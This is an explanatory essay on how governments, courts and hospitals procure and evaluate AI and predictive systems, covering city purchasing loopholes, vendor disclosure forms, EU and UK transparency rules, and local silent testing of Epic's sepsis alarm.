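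A decision can also change the outcome the system predicts. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, so a court that sets bail by predicted risk may increase that risk.

Another objection is that a system may predict the wrong thing. ImpactPro, a product from the health company Optum, helps choose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. People with poor access to care have lower costs than their illnesses would suggest, so even a perfect cost forecast would understate their needs.

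A score can also be equally reliable for two groups but have a higher false-alarm rate in one of them. Suppose a score flags people as likely to be re-arrested. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, it flags 60% of those who will be re-arrested, and 75% of its flags are correct. If 500 people in the first group will be re-arrested, the score correctly flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the other 500, a false-alarm rate of 20%. If 200 people in the second group will be re-arrested, it correctly flags 120 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, a rate of 5%. Fewer mistakes would lower both rates. But as long as the score is equally reliable in both groups and makes any false alarms, people in the first group who will not be re-arrested are still four times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

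The last two objections are about how people respond. Those who lose out need an explanation and a way to appeal, and providing both takes staff time that the system was supposed to save. People also adapt to whatever the system rewards. American transplant officials considered allocating kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. That would have favoured people whose kidneys failed young, and so weakened the incentive for people to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed.

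Wang and colleagues conclude that institutions should treat such systems as illegitimate until the developer and the institution justify them, and they provide 27 questions for the purpose. They rated eight systems against seven objections, but more than half of the 56 ratings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, sometimes because the developer disclosed so little.

Defenders of prediction reply that many decisions need only a forecast. Jon Kleinberg and other scholars give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a choice that has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues discuss this example and say they have found no policy problem that simple. But they accept that human judgement is noisy and biased, and that written rules are often crude and untested. They think a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm.

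They also ask less of a private employer than of a court, partly because a rejected applicant can usually try companies with other criteria. But in the pymetrics records, some people received negative recommendations everywhere they applied, which weakens that argument.

### What the present process achieves

To tell whether an AI system would be an improvement, a buyer needs to know how often its own staff make mistakes and how long they take. Few buyers seem to measure this first, though a sample of past cases would often be enough for a rough estimate. Buyers should also compare the system with simple methods. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. A formula using two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137.

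Buyers also need a baseline to judge promised savings. Privacy International asks whether a council should pay for a chatbot if residents choose to speak to a person anyway. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticises the British government for publicising a supposed £45 billion a year in productivity savings from digitisation. The committee thinks such figures damage the government's credibility and lead civil servants to believe that over-optimism is rewarded.

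### Buying, building or refusing

Most institutions have a strong case for buying. *Outsourced & Automated*, a 2023 report by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), attributes state and local purchases to austerity, difficulty in hiring and pressure to modernise. A ready-made product is available now, spreads its development costs over many customers, and may have a record elsewhere that a buyer can examine. A welfare office with a growing backlog, no programmers and no money to hire them can't wait for a system to be built in-house.

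Britain has instead built some of its AI tools itself. Its Incubator for AI, a government team of about 60 people, has built Extract for planning departments, Minute for transcribing meetings and Consult for sorting responses to public consultations. Wani (2026), in *How to build an AI team in government*, says that one of the team's applications could cut the processing time for most planning applications from eight weeks to four. The figure is a forecast, and Wani helped to write a playbook based on the team's experience. The playbook's advice includes good pay, a career ladder for technical staff and less red tape, which a national government can manage more easily than a county court can.

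By building its own tools, the government can make many of the policy choices that a seller would otherwise make, such as how Consult groups responses. Britain has also published some of its code. But Privacy International reported in 2025 that Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A government that builds on a supplier's model controls the instructions, interface and testing, while the supplier still controls the model's training, updates and price. Officials have about as much trouble as any other customer finding out why the model classifies a response in a certain way.

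Nearly every British public body also relies on the large American cloud companies for computing, according to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026). The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee says the public sector depends on a handful of technology suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, and that the government is "worryingly comfortable" with this.

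An institution depends less on a model's maker if it can download the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. The maker cannot alter or withdraw a copy the institution already holds, and confidential files can stay on the institution's own machines. Its staff also get white-box access, if they have the skill to use it. But the institution has to find computing power and people to run the model, and the maker may still keep the training data secret. Saran (2026), in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*, reports that Britain is funding access to computing for developers of open-source AI. That may widen the choice of models, but a school district would still need someone to operate one.

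A buyer can also turn down a system without keeping its present process. Wang and colleagues suggest written categories, like those governments used to decide who could get a COVID-19 vaccine first, which anyone can read and dispute. Where applicants outnumber places and nobody can predict success well, as with research grants, an institution could set a minimum standard and draw lots among those who meet it. Wang and colleagues doubt that a lottery would suit bail, where equal treatment matters more. Sometimes it is better to increase the supply of whatever is scarce, although that usually takes more money and political support than software does.

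### How seven US cities buy AI

How carefully a public body considers these choices depends on who sees the proposed purchase. The most detailed evidence comes from Johnson and colleagues, who interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most of the employees worked in technology or innovation departments. The researchers compared their accounts with the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and templates.

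All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, including the five that could not develop any themselves. The employees mentioned translation services, licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors, school bus routing and tools for allocating funds. One employee believed their city had never bought anything involving AI, but colleagues there said it had.

Cities differ in who can stop a purchase. In some, every department needs the IT office's approval to buy software. In others, the IT office only gives advice, and departments such as the police or the schools can buy without consulting it. The office's priorities also affect what it asks sellers. Cities with established privacy programmes asked about training data and consent. Employees in cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke considerably more favourably of AI for policing.

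The researchers found the cities through their own contacts and interviewed no sellers or residents. Large cities are over-represented. The study is therefore good evidence of how purchases can escape scrutiny, but weaker evidence of how many do.

### Purchases that avoid review

Some cities let employees make small purchases at their own discretion, often with a government payment card. The price limit varies, but purchases below it usually involve no competitive bidding or negotiated contract, so the city accepts the seller's standard terms. Free chatbots and cheap monthly subscriptions fall under the limit. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and the dollar-a-year offers that some AI companies have made to US federal agencies would fall under almost any limit. An IT director told Johnson and colleagues that his department could barely see what other departments were buying below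 the limit.

A procurement director explained that thresholds sort purchases by risk, using price as the measure. This works fairly well for vehicles and buildings, where the city's main risk is wasting money. For AI, price is a poor guide to how much a wrong output or a leak could harm residents. An expensive system for routing snow ploughs may at worst leave some streets uncleared, while a free transcription tool can send a confidential interview to a company that keeps the recording. In one city, an employee used such a tool, which collected data without proper consent, and the IT director worried that it could expose residents' information.

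Donations can avoid review for the same reason. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift. Some cities do examine gifts. One centrally reviews anything that involves an outside company, even if no money changes hands, because a donation still comes with a contract and a description of the work.

Purchases can also escape scrutiny when one government runs the competition and negotiates the contract, and others adopt it, often without reopening the terms. Kim and Kesari found that more than four in five of the 621 state AI contracts that EPIC collected came through NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing cooperative run by state procurement officers. Sharing contracts saves staff time and gives small buyers the bargaining power of a large group. But if the first government forgot to ask for bias testing, the contract won't require it for anyone else who adopts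 it.

NASPO ValuePoint says in defense of its contracts that experts from several states help write each solicitation and that outside professionals audit the prices and terms. These audits can show that a state is getting a good deal, but not that a fraud detector will work on that state's claims, which may differ from those of the state that led the purchase.

A city can also get AI without purchasing it, when sellers add AI features to products the city already uses, such as office software. Several city employees struggled to switch these features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

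Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal bidding process, though they did not count purchases. If they are right, reforms that only add questions to requests for proposals will miss most of the AI that cities use.

### Separate AI reviews

Three of the seven cities responded by setting up an AI review outside the normal purchasing steps. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a support ticket, whatever the tool's price. IT staff then assess what the tool could do to residents and how much scrutiny it deserves. A low-risk tool can get approval within a day. A high-risk one may need changes from the seller, rules for its use, public reporting and regular monitoring after launch. Reviewers said this sorting lets them spend their limited time on the systems that could do the most harm.

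San José, California, has a similar arrangement, which Kim and Kesari recommend to the states. The city's Digital Privacy Office rates each request by risk. For high-risk systems, it does an impact assessment and requires the seller to complete a standard questionnaire, the AI FactSheet. The office has no budget line and relies on existing IT staff, which suggests that other cities could afford such an office.

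A review covers only the tools that reviewers hear about. One city built its review into its existing online purchasing system, and a staff member there was fairly confident of catching any AI that came through it. Most of the cities had no such central system. Reviewers may also miss free tools, because an employee who opens a chatbot in a browser may never think to submit a request.

Reviewers also need the power to refuse. An IT director in the study, given the pseudonym Rebecca, worked in a city whose council required approval by AI reviewers. When she asked a seller for basic information about its model's performance, she was told it was "proprietary". Under city policy that answer was unacceptable, and she turned the product down. Reviewers in other cities received similar answers but had no authority over the final decision, and many of those purchases went ahead.

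## Reading what the seller discloses

A seller that answers a buyer's questions may still reveal little. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of the forms that sellers fill in for public buyers, quotes one company that told US local governments its product had "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". To interpret such a claim, a buyer needs to know what task the system performed, what data the seller tested it on and how the seller measured success. The buyer also needs a baseline and a breakdown of the results by the groups of people the system will serve.

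### Taking apart a claim of 90% accuracy

"Response accuracy" suggests a chatbot, and a chatbot's accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. Giving a library's opening hours is easier than working out whether someone qualifies for housing aid. Suppose 80% of the seller's test questions were easy, and the product got 98% of those right but only 58% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy would be 90%. In a city whose residents ask as many hard questions as easy ones, it would be right 78% of the time.

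"Internal testing" means that the seller ran the test, and probably chose the questions and marked the answers too. Scores are also less precise when the test has few questions. A product that gets 18 out of 20 right scores 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. For 900 out of 1,000, the range is about 88% to 92%. The questions may also have appeared in the system's training data, in which case the test shows little about how it handles new questions.

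The meaning of "accuracy" also depends on the grader, since one might accept any answer without a false statement while another might require the answer to be complete. For systems that look for rare cases, accuracy is close to useless. The sepsis alarm described earlier found 30 of the 50 true cases among 1,000 patients and raised 70 false alarms, which gives it an accuracy of 91%. An alarm that never went off would score 95%, because 950 of the patients did not have sepsis.

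Whether 90% accuracy is good depends on the alternative. It is worse than staff who answer 97% of the same questions correctly, but much better than a website where residents find the right answer half the time. A product can also have a high average and still serve one group badly. If nine in ten questions are in English and the rest in Spanish, a chatbot that is right 95% of the time in English and 45% in Spanish is right 90% of the time overall.

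A seller could fix most of this in a few lines. It might report that it tested the product on 600 questions sent in by residents of three cities, that two benefits officers marked 90% of the answers correct and complete (84% for Spanish), and that the cities' existing search page scored 60%. A buyer would still have to trust the seller, but would know what the seller was claiming.

### What sellers write on the FactSheet

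The AI FactSheet that San José requires for high-risk systems comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public-sector organisations. Sellers answer 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. More than 300 public bodies use the form, and hundreds of sellers have filled it in. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms, which governments can search for products. Its reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers.

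Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from companies that sell AI and ten from public bodies. Two researchers separately scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

Sellers did best at explaining what their products were for. Of the 39 forms, 16 got the top score for intended use and its limits, but 22 got the lowest score for training data. One of these 22 sellers wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without describing them. Another wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Ten more sellers named the type of data, such as past project files from municipal permitting departments, but rarely specified where it came from. A city can't tell from such an answer whether the permits in the data resemble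 its own.

Sellers' disclosures about performance were no better. Twenty-one forms gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure. No form got the top score for testing, which required the method as well as the results. None of the sellers that reported results had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products. One seller answered the performance question with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which helps a buyer estimate savings but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

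The seller of a chatbot for office staff gave one of the more candid answers. It said it counted a response as a success only if it was correct and addressed the question, and it reported 79.5% against a target of 90%. The seller's answer earned a middle score because it did not describe the test. A hurried buyer would probably still prefer the other product, with "90% response accuracy", although nobody can tell from the two figures which is better.

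These results may make the market look more open than it is, because the sellers had all chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, and those that stay away may reveal less. On the other hand, most sellers expect anything they write on the form to become public, and some may tell a serious customer more in private. The scores reflect the researchers' judgement of whether the answers give enough detail, not the quality of the products.

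### Why sellers hold back

Sellers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about competitors learning from what they disclosed. Written answers to a government can become public under freedom of information laws, and one seller feared that they "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without lawyers were the most worried.

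Such fears are a good reason to keep prompts and training techniques secret, but a weaker reason to withhold test results, since a company can publish its error rate on a described set of cases without revealing how the product works.

Other sellers said they did not have the information because they had built on models such as GPT-4 and could not find out what data those models were trained on. Some suggested that the form should let them pick the underlying model from a list, because "everyone is using GPT". This explains the gaps about training data but not the missing performance results, because a seller can test its finished product even if it knows nothing about the underlying model.

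The form also has to serve as an advertisement, because it appears in a public registry where customers may first see the product. One seller wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist in a city government said they did not care about the programming, only about how the product solves the problem.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that FactSheets are a poor basis for judging quality but can start a useful conversation. One seller, asked about conditions in which its product performs badly, wrote that results "totally depend on the use case". A buyer can reply by describing its own use and asking again. Another seller wrote that it controls bias through mandatory human review, and a buyer can ask who the reviewers are and what they check. A city privacy specialist recalled a seller that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted that the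 question was not a trap. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and they want governments to combine the forms with pilots, tests and independent audits.

Using a weak document to start a conversation with the seller is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from interviews with people who already value relationships between buyers and sellers. The study did not measure how often a follow-up question produces a better answer. The conversation also depends on the buyer having time and the seller wanting the contract, and an employee who buys a cheap monthly subscription has nobody to ask.

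### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", named after American slang for bad used cars, gives economists' standard account of what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose that half the products on a market are worth 100 to a buyer and half are worth 40. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 70. If a good product costs 80 to supply, its seller would lose at least 10 on every sale and so withdraws it. Buyers then realise that only the bad products remain, and will pay no more than 40.

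Buyers and good sellers lose by this, because each good product would have created a gain of 20 for them to share. If the share of good products is *q*, a buyer will pay up to 100*q* + 40(1 − *q*), which reaches 80 when *q* is two-thirds. Good sellers leave if the share is below two-thirds and stay if it is above, although they then earn less than their products are worth.

The reply is that good sellers need not put up with this, because they can disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed the argument in 1981. A seller who can prove that its product is worth 100 can charge up to 100, and buyers will suspect anyone who offers no proof. The reasoning also works with many grades of quality. Take four products worth 100, 80, 60 and 40:

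1. The best seller discloses, which leaves three silent products worth 60 on average.
2. The seller of the product worth 80 now does better by disclosing than by being taken for average.
3. That leaves two silent products worth 50 on average, so the seller of the one worth 60 discloses too.
4. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers know what its silence means.

If this held for AI, governments would need no disclosure rules, because good sellers would disclose voluntarily and governments could avoid the rest.

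The argument holds only if sellers can prove their claims. When buyers cannot check a claim, the seller of a product worth 40 can make the same claim as the seller of one worth 100. The claim then carries no information, and buyers go back to offering 70. Any seller can write "90% accuracy" on a form, whether or not it is true. The seller that reported 79.5% may even have hurt itself by being honest, since its figure looks worse than a rival's unexplained one.

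The argument can fail in other ways too. In the first example, a good seller gains 20 by proving its quality, so it will stay silent if revealing its secrets would cost it more than that. Some sellers stay silent because they don't know the answer, and a buyer can't tell them from sellers who are hiding it. The argument also assumes that staying silent leaves sellers worse off, but cities have gone ahead with purchases after sellers refused to answer.

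Akerlof's example leaves out reputation. A company that wants its contract renewed, or hopes to sell to the next city, has a reason not to exaggerate. One seller told Kuehnert and colleagues that sharing more with state and local governments had brought it better opportunities. Reputation protects buyers of transcription software better than it protects courts that buy risk scores, because staff soon notice transcription mistakes, while mistakes in risk scores may never come to light. The FactSheet study fits Akerlof's premise that buyers cannot tell good products from bad, but it has no evidence on whether good sellers are leaving the market.

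### What the makers of large models publish

Many sellers depend on what the makers of general-purpose models disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these makers on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the handling of security incidents. The average score in this third edition was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The Los Angeles court's software runs on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which belong to a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

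The drop since 2024 is partly due to stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, and the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves. But some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

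Most makers publish many test scores but tend to leave out the details an outsider would need to interpret or repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. A high published score therefore may not carry over to a buyer's own cases.

IBM's result suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. Companies that made the effort to write their own reports also scored considerably higher. DeepSeek and Alibaba release models that anyone can download but disclose little about them, and scored only 32 and 26.

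The total score is a rough guide for someone choosing a product. It measures how much a company discloses, not how good its models are, and it counts things like water use and the company's organisation chart. A court or hospital would learn more from a few indicators, such as whether the maker publishes a log of changes, whether outsiders can repeat its tests and whether it states a policy for retiring old versions.

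### What US agencies know about their riskiest systems

Public bodies have long used systems they know little about. In 2018, Brauneis and Goodman reported from records requests that agencies lacked basic facts, such as what data a system had learned from and which details about a person it used.

The AI inventories that federal agencies published for 2024 were the first in which they had to state whether they had a model's documentation and source code. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* analyses these inventories, in which agencies reported 1,757 AI systems and classed 227 as likely to affect people's safety or civil rights. Commercial sellers had developed more than half of the 227 without any agency involvement.

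For at least 25 of the high-risk systems, agencies said no documentation existed on the quality, composition or intended use of the training and test data. These systems included the algorithms that scan travellers' bodies for threats at airports and borders. The Veterans Health Administration was acquiring a model to predict chronic disease but could not say how the company had obtained the veterans' medical records used to train it.

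Agencies had no access to source code for at least 105 systems, or about 63% of those for which they answered the question. The missing documentation is probably more serious, because reading a machine-learning system's code reveals little about how often the system is wrong. The true numbers may be higher, because agencies skipped the documentation question for 51 systems, and the departments of Justice, Education and Transportation had not published their inventories when Gizmodo did its count. Some systems were still in development, so a few gaps may have closed before anyone used them.

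Rules issued under President Biden required agencies to evaluate risky systems thoroughly and to get access to the information they needed. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, warned against burdensome requirements, and the US Chamber of Commerce said the government should not ask for any specific training data. Sellers preferred scorecards, which describe a model's data and techniques in general terms and leave out trade secrets. Cari Miller, co-founder of the nonprofit AI Procurement Lab, called scorecards "not a bad starting point, but only a starting point". The Trump administration replaced the Biden rules with its own in April 2025.

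### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The high-risk category covers many uses in hiring, education, public benefits, policing and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online edition of the relevant part of the Act, lists what the instructions must contain.

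| What a buyer needs to know | What the instructions must contain |
|---|---|
| Task | The system's intended purpose |
| Measure | The expected level of accuracy and the metrics used |
| Test data | Relevant information, "when appropriate" |
| Groups covered | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" |
| Comparison | Nothing |

A bare "90% response accuracy" would probably fall short of this. A supplier that gives false figures would also risk a fine under the Act, which addresses the weakness in the economists' argument. But the two "when appropriate" clauses leave room for dispute, and buyers will have to work out for themselves whether a system works better than their current process.

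None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the starting dates, citing delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

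Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could buy a CV screener in 2026 and use it for years without ever receiving the instructions. A supplier may also decide that a product on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and so falls outside the rules. It must then document that judgement and enter the product in an EU database, though the new regulation has shortened the entry.

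Makers of general-purpose models already have a separate duty to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and makers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before it took effect. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026.

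Compliance is patchy. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that tracks the summaries, has found 80 of them and grades each for transparency and usefulness. The French company Pleias got an A+ on both for its newest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

AIAL also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none that it could find. Several are IBM's, although IBM ranked first in the Transparency Index. The list is preliminary, and AIAL may have missed some summaries because makers don't publish them in a consistent place or format, which would also make them hard for a buyer to find.

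Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers on 24 August 2026. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Answers on those subjects may make the models safer, but a welfare office will not learn from them whether a product can summarise its case files.

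### Britain's public records of algorithms

Britain puts the duty to disclose on the public body that uses a system. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the body fills in a template on how a tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions, and the government publishes the result. The standard dates from 2021 and became mandatory for central government in 2024, according to Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues, in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages the rest of the public sector, including councils, to take part but does not require it.

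*Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government had published 125 records by spring 2026. Departments had also met a target to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every tool they had identified by March 2025 that fell within the standard's scope. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments, or any tool that a department did not know it was using.

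These records help later buyers more than the first. An official considering a product can look up whether a department already uses it and ask that department how it has performed. But a department can record only what it knows, so if a seller refuses to explain its training data, that information will be missing from the public record too. Departments may also leave out information that would harm someone's commercial interests, which is the reason sellers most often give for disclosing little.

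## Testing the system on the buyer's own cases

Even honest and complete disclosure describes how a product performed on other people's cases, and the same product can perform differently on the buyer's. For example, the share of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value) depends on how common the condition is, so no seller can quote a figure that holds for every customer. Suppose a sepsis alarm catches 60% of sepsis cases and also goes off for 5% of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 80 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it raises 48 correct alarms and 46 false ones, so about half of its alarms are correct. In a hospital where only 20 in 1,000 do, it raises 12 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about one in five is correct.

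### How to run a local test

A buyer can test a system without learning the seller's methods, because it only has to put in cases and record what comes out. The work has five steps:

1. Collect recent cases from the buyer's own files, with outcomes that it already knows. They should include awkward ones, such as bad scans and incomplete forms, and none that the seller used to train the system.
2. Before anyone sees a result, write down what counts as a correct output, which measure will decide the matter and what score the system has to reach.
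3. Run the system silently on new cases as they arrive. The buyer stores the outputs, but the staff who handle the cases don't see them.
4. Find out how well staff do on the same cases without the system.
5. Break the results down by the groups of people the system will serve.

Hospitals can usually check a system's answer against what turned out to be wrong with the patient, but a benefits office may have only the caseworker's original decision to compare against. If that decision was wrong, a system that repeated the mistake would be marked correct. The office can instead ask two experienced officers to decide a sample of cases again, separately and without seeing the original decision or the system's output. Cases on which they disagree may have no clear answer, so the rate of disagreement puts a rough limit on the score any system could reach.

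Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, ran a test of this kind in 2024, before considering whether to use a sepsis alarm from the hospital software company Epic. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The hospitals had adapted the alarm with their own records from 2023, which did not overlap with the test. The team calculated the minimum sample size it needed. For more than five months, the alarm scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and no clinician saw the scores.

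Clinicians should not see the alarm during the test because the usual definitions of sepsis depend partly on whether they ordered cultures and antibiotics. If they saw the alarm, they might order both in response, which would help create the evidence that the alarm was right. A fraud score has the same effect when investigators look hardest at the claims it flags.

A silent run can also reveal practical faults. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of software for choosing heart drugs, recommends checking for missing data, delays and kinds of patients the model does not cover. Britain's National Health Service has used the method to evaluate software that reads chest X-rays. The silent results helped staff choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest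 X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. But the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that practice varies widely and that healthcare has no formal guidance on silent tests.

Mass General Brigham's results show why a buyer should decide how it will measure accuracy before it sees the results. A common measure for risk scores is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. There were 5,832 cases under one definition and 2,366 under another, and the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition. Each definition has a legitimate use, but a team that chose one after seeing the results could pick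 the one with the highest AUC.

### A sepsis alarm that did worse than its seller reported

Hundreds of US hospitals had already installed the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The alarm flagged 843 of these cases and missed the other 1,709. It also flagged 6,128 stays in which the patient did not develop sepsis, for a total of 6,971 flagged stays.

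| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

These counts give the measures that a hospital needs:

- Sensitivity: 843 / 2,552 = 33%
- Positive predictive value: 843 / 6,971 = 12%
- Flagged patients for each true case: 6,971 / 843 = about 8

Staff would therefore have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and relying on the alarm alone, they would have missed two-thirds of cases. The alarm was right 80% of the time, while one that never went off would have been right 93% of the time.

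The alarm looked even less useful when compared with existing practice. Without its help, clinicians had given antibiotics in time to 660 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, which left 183 whose treatment it might have speeded up. The hospital would have had to look into about 38 flagged patients for each of those 183.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that standard by flagging patients whom clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in federal quality measures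 and did not credit alarms that came after a clinician had acted.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. A seller can thus report an accurate figure that doesn't measure what the hospital wants to know. Epic also objected to the study's alert threshold. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company says that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses because it reduces false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss all 1,709 cases that the alarm missed at the lower threshold, and probably more.

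Other hospitals got different results from the same version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% in two county emergency departments. The alarm did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A good result from somewhere else could easily have misled a hospital with many such patients.

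### What the newer version does

The 2021 result applies to the original version of Epic's product, not the one the company now promotes. Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each customer can adapt to its own records. According to the company, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

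*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same patients at four US health systems. The new version was better at every site and on every measure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine group, near Boston, tested the new version without adapting it to their records. For version 2, the table uses thresholds at which the alarm catches about 60% of cases, which makes the last column easier to compare.

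| Test | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not adapted | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

This time, most of the independent results are as good as the seller's own figures or better. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.83 and 0.88 from its tests of version 2. The new version also gives clinicians more warning. An earlier study found that version 1 did slightly worse than guessing when the researchers excluded scores from after treatment had begun. In most comparisons of that kind, version 2's performance dropped little or not at all.

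But most alarms are still false, and the sites differ a great deal. To catch 60% of cases, one health system in the four-site study needed a threshold score of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many more cases than it expected, or swamp its staff with alarms. At the University of Michigan, the researchers also had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases, because those patients met the definition within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on scores that early. A hospital whose laboratory is slow to return blood counts would need to know about this limit.

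The overall result can also hide poor results on the patients who matter most. In 68% of the visits at Mass General Brigham, the patient went home from the emergency department, and the alarm could easily give most of these patients low scores. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

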